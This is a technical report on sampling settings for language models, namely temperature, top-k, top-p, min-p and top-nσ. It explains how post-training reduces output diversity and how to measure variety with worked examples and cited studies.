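# Sampling settings for varied language-model output: top-p, top-k, repetition penalties, classifier-free guidance, and their limits

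## How a language model chooses its words, and what alignment changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A much simpler procedure, called decoding, then uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Much of the software that runs language models lets users adjust decoding with temperature, top-k, top-p, repetition penalties and, less often, classifier-free guidance. People change these settings when the output is too wild or too uniform, as when ten requests for a product name return ten near-copies. Uniformity can come from decoding or from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and whether the settings can fix it depends on the cause.

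### From scores to a token

For each token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of them, the model computes one raw score, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the scores need converting before they can serve as probabilities. The softmax formula does this:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to one. Adding five to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits.

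Take the text "The sky over the harbour was" and pretend that the vocabulary has just four tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 3 | 86.7% | 66.2% | 48.6% |
| clear | 2 | 11.7% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| dark | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 17.9% |
| plaid | −2 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

A low temperature sharpens the next-token distribution and a high one flattens it, but the ranking stays the same at every temperature, with "grey" the most likely candidate and "plaid" the least. Flattening raises the probability of the least likely candidate by the largest factor. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 doubles the probability of "dark" but makes "plaid" about nine times as likely. No temperature, however low, reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

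Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares drawing from such a distribution to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The piece the dart hits determines the next token. The program appends that token to the text, runs the model again to get new logits, and draws again, until it draws an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. The network's calculation is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the draws. Because the model conditions on each token drawn, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at a single word and stay different from then on.

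Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no random sampling, so it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the best continuation after A has probability 0.3 while the best after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a pair of probability 0.18, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search can avoid this by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps the few with the highest total probability. A beam of two would have kept B and found the more probable pair.

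Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same text. This is not a drawback when the input nearly determines the output. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, says that beam search suits translation and summarisation but not dialogue or stories.

### Why the likeliest text is dull and the unlikely tail is dangerous

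The most probable text is not necessarily the best. A biased coin, an example Aboulalaâ also uses, shows why. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads. Yet that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary one has around ten tails. Ordinary writing similarly includes a less predictable word every so often, and those words carry most of the information. The most probable text leaves them out, and hardly anyone writes like that.

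Loops have another cause. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model trained only to predict web text, gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. A rule that always picks the most likely token cannot escape such a loop. In their best-known example, beam search continues a news item about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university. They conjecture that larger models alone would not fix this, because people avoid stating the obvious and human text therefore never stays at maximum probability. Their experiments with GPT-2 could not settle whether this is right.

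Sampling avoids the loop but can pick tokens that make no sense. Softmax gives every token some probability, and training does little to push the absurd ones close to zero. It penalizes the model heavily for giving near-zero probability to a token that occurs in the training text, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to one that never occurs. These small probabilities add up over the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, forming what Holtzman and colleagues call an "unreliable tail". Aboulalaâ uses 3% as an illustrative total, which would give a text of 500 tokens about one chance in four million of avoiding the tail. Many rare tokens are harmless, but even if only 0.1% of the probability lay on tokens that ruin the text, about 39% of such texts would contain one.

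Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used it to generate stories from short prompts. Beam search had produced short, generic text, and fully random sampling let in very unlikely words, a kind of mistake that was absent from the model's training and that it handled badly. They instead drew each word from the ten most probable candidates, which is top-k sampling with k = 10. A year later, Holtzman and colleagues objected that no fixed k suits both a position where hundreds of words would do and one where only a single word is right. They proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It performed best in their own comparison.

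Top-k and top-p were originally meant to prevent incoherent text during sampling. They made varied output usable, but at any single step they can only remove options. If one answer already dominates a model's distribution, truncation cannot make the output more varied.

### What post-training does to the distribution

GPT-2 was a base model, meaning it had learned only to continue text. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes one or more of three stages.

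In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to make those answers more probable. Each prompt usually has only one example answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out that if nothing limits this training, the model will eventually give that answer a probability of one.

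Preference optimisation uses comparisons, in which a person or another model judges which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but fits the language model directly to the comparisons. A last stage, common for mathematics and code, uses reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test.

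For training that maximises a reward under a drift penalty, theory gives the ideal end point exactly. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, the final probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model, r is the reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. Say two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 10 the better-rewarded answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 50 it becomes 148 times as likely. The formula treats an answer that is wrong and an answer that is a shade less popular in the same way, so a slight majority among the people who did the comparing can turn into near-unanimity in the model.

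Post-training is meant to narrow a model's answers somewhat, since a question like 7 × 8 has only one correct answer. But it also makes the model less likely to give other good answers when a prompt has several. As a result, aligned models (models after post-training) answer the same prompt more uniformly than their base models do. This is usually called diversity collapse, and the rest of this report builds on it.

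Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage. One line of Olmo 3, trained on reasoning traces from only two teacher models, lost most of its variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning. DPO removed more variety from a line with broader training data than it did from the first. No single stage explains the loss, and the training data seem to matter as much as the method. Part of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, and the size of that part varied by task.

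The evidence suggests that model size does not explain the uniformity. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares a base model and an aligned model, both with three billion parameters, and finds that the base model's output is varied while the aligned model's has collapsed. The aligned model is also more competent, however, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of competence. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that diversity falls with size among post-trained models but not among base models.

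Earlier work described in *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models asked for a random draw tend to settle on one answer, and more so after every stage of post-training. The same models can correctly describe the distribution they were supposed to draw from, which suggests that the loss is in their draws rather than in their knowledge of the distribution.

Dierking and colleagues make a related distinction between what a model does with a neutral prompt and what it can still do with a more explicit one. A model can favor one view by default and still argue the other on request. But when they trained models toward one side of questions about cultural values, the models' default responses narrowed first, and then their response to explicit instructions weakened too.

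### Three kinds of variety

"More variety" can mean three things, and a setting that improves one of them may leave the others where they were.

Output can vary within one text, among repeated answers from the same model, and among different models. A looping story lacks the first kind of variety, and a model that gives the same idea all fifty times it is asked lacks the second. The third concerns whether a different model would have produced something else. The first kind does not guarantee the second. A repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, can stop a greedily decoded story from looping, but every run will still return the same story. Similarly, fifty stories can each have a rich vocabulary and all be about a lighthouse keeper.

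Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish repetition within one model from similarity among models, and report both. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the largest group of replies compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Four out of five replies used the river, but the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, and they reject the original description of the replies as two clusters. The disagreement matters in practice because a sampler can only choose alternatives that still have some probability.

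Switching models adds less variety than one might hope. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word examples of various categories from 105 models, and 27 of them gave only answers that at least one other model also gave. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. But most of the divergence among the unusual models came from sampling, and under greedy decoding their answers moved closer to the common ones. Across 18 models, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds answers that share their meaning but differ in phrasing, so a reader who looks only for repeated sentences may overestimate their variety.

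### The order of work

Anyone who wants more varied output should therefore start by deciding which kind of variety is missing, collecting a batch of answers at the current settings, and scoring them for quality and variety. The variety score needs a baseline, because answers to the same prompt will be somewhat similar just from sharing a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues base much of their criticism on the lack of a suitable baseline.

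The sampler is the next thing to check because it is easy to change. A temperature of 0.2 or a small k left over from a template can make answers similar even without any effect from alignment. If the answers still agree in substance at a temperature of 1 with little truncation, the next step is to diagnose the model itself, ideally by running its base model on the same prompts. Different prompts, a mixture of models or changes in training are worth considering only after that. Raising the temperature without this diagnosis is often a poor trade. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, a temperature of 1.5 restored some diversity, but the loss in quality outweighed the benefit of the extra variety.

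## Deciding what variety is wanted and measuring it

A user has to choose the measure before changing any settings, because some settings raise some scores automatically. A repetition penalty, for example, tends to increase the number of different words even if every story keeps the same plot. A very high temperature raises almost any measure of difference by filling the answers with nonsense. Someone who tries ten settings before choosing a measure will usually find a score that went up.

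The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues collected sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3 models before and after post-training on reasoning traces. A word-based variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a meaning-based score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. After training, the stories were more alike but used more varied words. The word-based score suits an editor worried about stock phrases, and the meaning-based score suits someone collecting plots.

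### Counting words

The oldest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The distinct score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Counting single words, ten answers that total 1,000 words and use 400 different words score 0.4. The score's main fault is that it falls as a text gets longer, because more of the words have already occurred. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists had the same problem when they measured children's speech, because a child who said more scored lower. A decoding setting that only shortens a model's answers will therefore appear to increase variety.

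Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), replaces the total with the number of different tokens that random drawing would produce:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens, C the total number of tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. If all tokens are equally likely, (V − 1)/V is the chance that one draw misses a particular token. Raising this to the power C gives the chance that all C draws miss it. The square bracket is therefore the chance that the token appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different tokens.

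With a vocabulary of 30,522, random drawing would produce about 984 different tokens in 1,000 draws and about 29,400 in 100,000. The correction therefore barely changes the score of a short batch but more than triples that of a very long one. Real language is also far from random drawing, since "the" recurs within a sentence or two. Liu and colleagues found that EAD held steady as length increased on film subtitles but fell on Twitter posts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the score length-independent, a stronger claim than those tests support. Comparing batches of similar length is safer than relying on the correction.

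Liu and colleagues tested whether EAD agrees with readers by asking crowdworkers to rate the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for the plain score and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.62 for the plain score and 0.65 for EAD, a difference too small to mean much with ten systems.

N-gram scores cannot show whether two differently worded answers make the same point. A score for a whole batch also counts repetition within each answer as well as between answers, so one looping story can lower it. Base models are prone to loops, which may explain part of the low starting score in the Olmo comparison.

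### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers in the batch.

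Mean embedding distance is an average over pairs, so it doesn't show how the answers are distributed among ideas. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. A hundred answers split evenly between two ideas then have an average similarity of 0.80. The average is also 0.80 if seventy answers share one idea and the other thirty each have their own, although that batch contains 31 ideas instead of two.

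The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers. To compute it for n answers, one puts all the similarities into a table with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the batch lies along each independent direction and add up to one. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues. Identical answers score 1, and n answers with no similarity to each other score n. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found a Vendi score of 6.9 out of 16 for the base model and about 2.6 for the post-trained ones.

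This score is easier to interpret than an average distance, but it is not a count of ideas. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 score 1.53. Sixteen answers with a similarity of 0.7 to each other score only 3.9, even if each has a different idea. Similarity levels also differ between embedding models, so only scores from the same model are comparable.

For opinions, what the answers claim matters more than whether they share a topic. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one answer contradicts or follows from another. On a set of contested questions, the reasoning-trained Olmo model still gave answers that contradicted each other, although their embeddings had moved close together. The classifier could not show whether the model was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent.

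### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Jiang and colleagues, who argued that language models converge on the same answers, took a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. As a baseline, they used pairs of answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed this baseline and found a median similarity of about 0.11, with only one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary by comparison because the paired answers can be on unrelated subjects. One might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two competent answers to the same prompt will be more alike than such a pair.

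A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways. On 15 prompts, a language model read the answers and assigned each to one core idea. On 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, which is partly circular because the similarities are also calculated from the embeddings. The two methods gave similar medians.

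| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (read from the text) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups (from embeddings) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Two different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.1 higher. Much of what looked like convergence comes from the ideas being responses to the same question, in the same language and format.

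The real same-prompt pairs still pass 0.8 about three times as often as the different-idea pairs when the ideas are identified by reading, and about twice as often when the groups come from embeddings. On this evidence, the convergence that Jiang and colleagues reported is real but smaller than their comparison implied. It is unclear how much smaller, because the stricter baseline also consists of model-written answers, and any house style the models share would raise it too.

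No fixed similarity threshold would solve the problem, because the typical similarity between groups of answers ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. Similarity also doesn't identify shared ideas well. Given one pair of answers with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, the same-idea pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Anyone using embeddings to measure variety should build a baseline for each prompt by reading a batch of answers, marking which ones have different ideas, and taking the median similarity between those. They can then compare a batch from a new setting with that median and with the old batch, using the same embedding model and number of answers.

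### Counting ideas

If a person has to read the batch anyway, the ideas themselves can be counted. The reader, or a language model standing in for one, gives each answer a label for its main idea. The simplest summary is the share of the most common label. A fuller one is the effective number, the exponential of the entropy:

exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of each idea. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If one of them takes 85% of the answers and the others 5% each, it falls to 1.8.

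The metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected show how much measured variety depends on the unit of counting. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers, 50 per model, compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, which by itself would suggest a varied batch.

This is because some answers contained more than one metaphor. Of the 750 answers, 617 committed to a single comparison, 132 offered a list to choose from, and one made a comparison without asserting anything about time. The 6.23 is based on all 1,229 comparisons, half of which came from the lists.

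| Comparison | In 617 single-metaphor answers | In 132 lists |
|---|---|---|
| River | 525 | 79 |
| Sculptor | 22 | 116 |
| Pickpocket | 32 | 91 |
| Weaver | 24 | 78 |
| All others | 14 | 248 |
| Total | 617 | 612 |

Among the answers that give a single metaphor, 85.1% use the river, and the effective number of metaphors drops to 1.86. Only five of the 15 models wrote lists, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in lists. For a product that shows its user one metaphor per request, 1.86 is the relevant figure. The 6.23 describes the variety available to someone who reads every list to the end.

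One verbose model can have the same effect. In the older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 43 models had an effective number of 7.11. Removing one model that replied with long brainstorming lists lowered it to 2.05.

Idea counts depend on how finely the reader divides ideas, and there is no agreed way to do this. A reader could count "ocean" and "tide" as rivers, or could treat the river that carries everything away and the river nobody steps into twice as separate ideas. Either decision changes the effective number, so the reader has to apply the same labelling rules to every batch, preferably without knowing which setting produced which answer. The labels in this case were fairly stable. When a separate instance of the model relabelled 100 answers from each pool without seeing the earlier labels, its main comparison matched one of the existing labels for all 100 answers in the newer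 pool and 96 in the older.

Metaphors about time also vary unusually little. Across twelve topics, the effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for metaphors about change to 4.90 for metaphors about nature, and it was 1.63 for time. A setting tested on only one prompt may therefore look useless or excellent because of the prompt.

### Counting only acceptable answers

None of these measures accounts for whether the answers are any good, and broken answers can differ from each other in many ways. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A base model looked the most varied by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. Having another language model rate similarity did not help, since its ratings followed the temperature and did not seem to reflect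 quality.

One proposed measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different acceptable answers divided by the number of attempts. For programs, an answer is acceptable if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code looks different. This avoids both embeddings and judges, but the standard for acceptability is weak, since a program that always returns zero would pass.

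By this measure, preference-tuned models (models trained on comparisons or with reinforcement learning) did better than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning was clear for reinforcement learning but not statistically reliable for DPO alone. Among the programs that ran, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

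An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 of one model's 32 programs run and 9 of those behave differently from one another, while 24 of another model's 32 programs run and 14 of those behave differently. The second model produces more usable variety per attempt (44% against 28%), but the first has more variety among its working programs (90% against 58%). If failures are very easy to discard, sampling the first model more often may be better. If a user sees every answer, the second model is better.

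The evidence that preference tuning increases usable variety is much weaker for stories than for programs. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality and similarity of answers to 100 writing prompts. Their statistical summary again favours preference tuning, but the scores for individual models are mixed. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 9.9 out of 100. A version with supervised fine-tuning scored 19.8, and adding DPO lowered that to 18.1. Meta's own assistant version scored 6.0, below the base model.

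Karouzos and colleagues distinguish a real loss of variety from a drop in errors by computing embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the fall in variety remained among the correct answers. On short Python problems only 38% remained, so most of the apparent loss there came from having fewer wrong answers.

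For batches of different sizes, Shypula and colleagues use the share of pairs that differ, but they count a working program and a failed one as different, so failures can raise the score. Ten identical working programs and ten crashes would score 0.53, while twenty identical working programs would score zero. Removing the failures before forming the pairs, as they do when they compare working programs only, avoids the problem.

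### Comparing with a reference

Every measure so far uses only the model's own answers, so it cannot show what the model leaves out. Precision and recall together can, because they compare the model's output with a reference distribution, such as human writing. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible under the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model covers.

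In the simplest version, an answer counts as covered if the model gives it any probability at all. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, note that temperature cannot change this. Since softmax leaves no text at zero, recall would always be perfect. They use a version that compares amounts of probability:

precision: α_λ = Σ min(λ·P(x), Q(x))

recall: β_λ = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

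P(x) is the probability of text x under the reference and Q(x) its probability under the model. λ sets how large a mismatch to tolerate. A large λ gives the precision and a small one gives the recall. At λ = 0.1, for example, any text that the model produces at least a tenth as often as the reference does counts fully toward recall.

Suppose people divide evenly among four metaphors for time, and a model gives the river 97% and the other three 1% each. Precision at λ = 10 is 1, because people use every metaphor the model produces. Recall at λ = 0.1 is 0.25 for the river plus 0.1 for each of the others, or 0.55. Recall would reach 1 if each of the others had 2.5%, although the river would still have 92.5%. A single recall figure can therefore be high even when one answer dominates, and Verine and colleagues trace a curve over different values of λ.

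In practice, it is hard to find a reference to compare the output against. Researchers cannot list all possible texts, so they estimate coverage from samples, commonly by checking which texts lie near each other, and the result depends on how they define nearness. They also need suitable human answers to compare with the model's. For example, the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that uses it often may be copying people faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

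### How many answers to collect

Rare ideas are easy to miss in a small batch. If an idea appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Seeing an idea with a 2% share with 95% probability therefore takes at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 answers, which rounds up to 149. An idea with a 10% share takes 29, and one with a 1% share takes 299. Fifty answers, the number per model in the metaphor experiments, would include a given 2% idea only 64% of the time. An idea that doesn't appear in fifty answers could still have a true share of nearly 6%.

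Batches must also be the same size if the score is the number of different ideas divided by the number of answers. A model with four equally likely ideas will produce an average of about 3.6 of them in eight answers, for a score of 0.45. In a hundred answers it will almost certainly produce all four, for a score of 0.04. Two randomly chosen answers have a 75% chance of differing in both cases, so the share of differing pairs is the better measure when batch sizes vary.

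Chance affects the measured share of even the most common answer. If 80% of fifty answers use the river, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 70% under a new setting could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true fall of that size four times out of five takes about 290 answers per setting.

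## Setting temperature, top-k and top-p

After scoring a baseline batch, the user can start changing the settings. Temperature, top-k and top-p all act on the same list of probabilities, and simple algebra shows how far each can change it. Programs can apply them in different orders, so at high temperatures two programs with identical settings can produce very different text.

### Sort, cut, rescale, draw

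At each step, a truncating sampler sorts the tokens from most to least probable, cuts the list at some point, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. Top-k cuts after a fixed number of tokens, and top-p cuts once the total probability of the tokens kept reaches a fixed threshold. Min-p multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction and drops every token whose probability is below the result. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposes min-p as a replacement for top-p and recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

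Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and has six candidates for the next token.

| Token | No cut | Top-k 3 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 40% | 50.6% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| thief | 24% | 30.4% | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| teacher | 15% | 19.0% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| thread | 12% | 0 | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| mirror | 6% | 0 | 0 | 6.2% |
| glacier | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

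Top-p 0.9 stops after "thread" because the first four tokens add up to 91%. Min-p 0.1 drops every token below 4%, a tenth of the top token's 40%, so it keeps "mirror" but removes "glacier".

None of these cuts changes the odds between the tokens that survive. Rescaling divides every survivor by the same total S, and

(p_i / S) / (p_j / S) = p_i / p_j

so "river" is 1.67 times as likely as "thief" in every column. Cutting from the bottom also always lowers the effective number. Let q be the probability of the least likely of n tokens, H the entropy before its removal and H′ the entropy afterwards. Then

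H − H′ = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − q H′

Since q is at most 1/n, the first term is at least q ln n. The last term subtracts at most q ln(n − 1), because no distribution over n − 1 tokens has entropy above ln(n − 1). The middle term is never negative, so the entropy falls. Removing further tokens one at a time lowers it again.

Temperature works on the ratios instead. From the softmax formula,

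p_i(T) / p_j(T) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T) = (p_i / p_j)^(1/T)

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, because a ratio above one stays above one when raised to any positive power. At a temperature of 2, "river" is still more likely than "thief", but only by a factor of 1.29. The formula is undefined at T = 0, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that programs offering that value usually switch to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

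At any single step, extra variety has to come from temperature, and truncation helps only if it makes a higher temperature usable. In the example, raising the temperature to 2 without truncation increases the effective number from 4.6 to 5.5. Applying top-p 0.9 after that temperature keeps five tokens and gives 4.8, slightly above the original. Top-k 3 at the same temperature gives 2.9. Combining a high temperature with a tight cut can therefore produce less variety than sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

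### What a high temperature does to the tail

Now suppose the model is nearly certain, and the same six tokens have probabilities of 97%, 1.5%, 0.8%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.1 each keep only "river", so every run prints the same token.

Real vocabularies also have a long tail of unlikely tokens. If we add 100,000 junk tokens with a probability of one in a billion each, together they have a ten-thousandth of the probability. At a temperature of 2, each weight becomes its square root. The top token's weight barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.985, but each junk token's weight grows from 0.000000001 to about 0.00003. The junk tokens' weights now add up to 3.16 and those of the six real candidates to 1.34, so the junk tokens get 70% of the probability.

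| At temperature 2 | Tokens kept | river | Other five | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 100,006 | 21.9% | 7.8% | 70.3% |
| Top-p 0.9 after temperature | about 85,800 | 24.3% | 8.7% | 67.0% |
| Top-k 40 | 40 | 73.6% | 26.3% | 0.08% |
| Min-p 0.05 after temperature | 4 | 78.2% | 21.8% | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 or min-p 0.05 before temperature | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Top-p does almost nothing here because the six candidates hold only 30% of the probability, so it has to add about 85,800 junk tokens to reach 90%. Top-k keeps 34 junk tokens. Together they have a 0.08% chance of being picked at each step, which still adds up over a long text. Min-p removes all the junk tokens because none has a probability near 5% of the top token's.

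Real models behave in much the same way. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) logged how many tokens each rule kept at every step while ten models wrote long texts. When temperature was applied first, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p 0.1. The size of the jump depends on the model. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p still kept a median of one token on Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, but at least 28,000 on three others. Roush and colleagues suspect that Gemma's built-in cap on logits is the reason, but they did not test this.

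### Which comes first

The last two rows of the table use the same min-p and temperature values and differ only in which of the two the program applies first. According to Roush and colleagues, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running open models, apply temperature before truncation. llama.cpp truncates first by default, and the blog post *Sampling args in llama-server* shows temperature last in its default chain.

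For top-k the order makes no difference, because temperature never changes which k tokens are on top. For min-p the difference has an exact formula. If temperature comes first, a token survives when (p_i / p_max)^(1/T) is at least the chosen fraction m, which is the same as

p_i / p_max ≥ m^T

At a temperature of 2, a min-p of 0.05 therefore acts like a min-p of 0.0025 on the original probabilities. This keeps the fourth token, at 0.4%, but not the fifth, at 0.2%. To keep the tokens that a min-p of m would keep at a temperature of 1, the user has to enter m^(1/T), which is 0.22 for m = 0.05 at a temperature of 2. This helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues suggest values of 0.5 to 0.7 for very high temperatures, although they warn that such values usually reduce diversity.

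Low temperatures tighten the cut in the same way. At a temperature of 0.6, a min-p of 0.1 acts like a min-p of 0.25 at temperature 1. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025), whose method drops tokens below a probability cut-off, lowers that cut-off when it tests a temperature of 0.6, since the old value would remove more tokens than before.

Top-p has no such conversion, because its cut depends on the whole distribution. In the first example, applying top-p 0.9 before a temperature of 2 keeps four tokens and gives "river" a probability of 34%. Applying it after the temperature keeps five tokens and gives "river" 30%. In the second example, the same change of order increases the number of tokens kept from one to about 85,800.

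Roush and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens ruin text at high temperatures. They applied each truncation rule at a temperature of 1, then sampled from the remaining tokens at the higher temperature. Min-p then kept its ordinary quality up to a temperature of 3. Top-p recovered only partly, because it keeps many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps even at a temperature of 1, where it kept a median of 2 tokens but an average of 73. The order of truncation and temperature matters much less at everyday temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reversed the order for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy on two question sets changed by at most four points.

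Truncating before applying temperature is safer, but it can make temperature useless for adding variety. In the near-certain example, truncation leaves only "river", so the model picks it at any temperature. Applying temperature first, with min-p 0.05, lets the model pick other metaphors about 22% of the time. This gives the user the variety they wanted if alignment training has pushed the model toward one metaphor. But if the 97% token is the second half of a name the story has already used, the alternatives are mistakes. The two cases can have identical probabilities, so a rule that uses only probabilities can't distinguish them.

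Nguyen and colleagues give a real example. After a sentence defining a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, their model gives "light" a 98.3% probability of being the next word and "sunlight" 1.3%. At a temperature of 3, top-p gives "light" only 38.2% and also keeps "water" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%, so the text still makes sense, but the only added variety is a near-synonym.

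### Cuts that temperature cannot move

Min-p removes tokens whose logits are more than a fixed distance below the top logit. With m = 0.1, that distance is 2.3. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between logits but not this distance, so more tokens are kept. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a distance that shrinks along with the gaps.

They looked at the logits a Llama 3 model gave to its whole vocabulary and found a bell curve of irrelevant tokens with a few real candidates far above it. In one example the best candidate was about ten standard deviations above the mean. The obvious rule would be to keep whatever stands out from the bell curve. However, they found that the further the top token stood above the mean, the fewer plausible alternatives there were, which is the opposite of what such a rule assumes. They therefore measure downward from the top and keep every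 token with

z_i ≥ z_max − nσ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits. Dividing the logits by T divides both the gap to the top and σ by T, so the same tokens pass at every temperature. They found that n = 1 works well.

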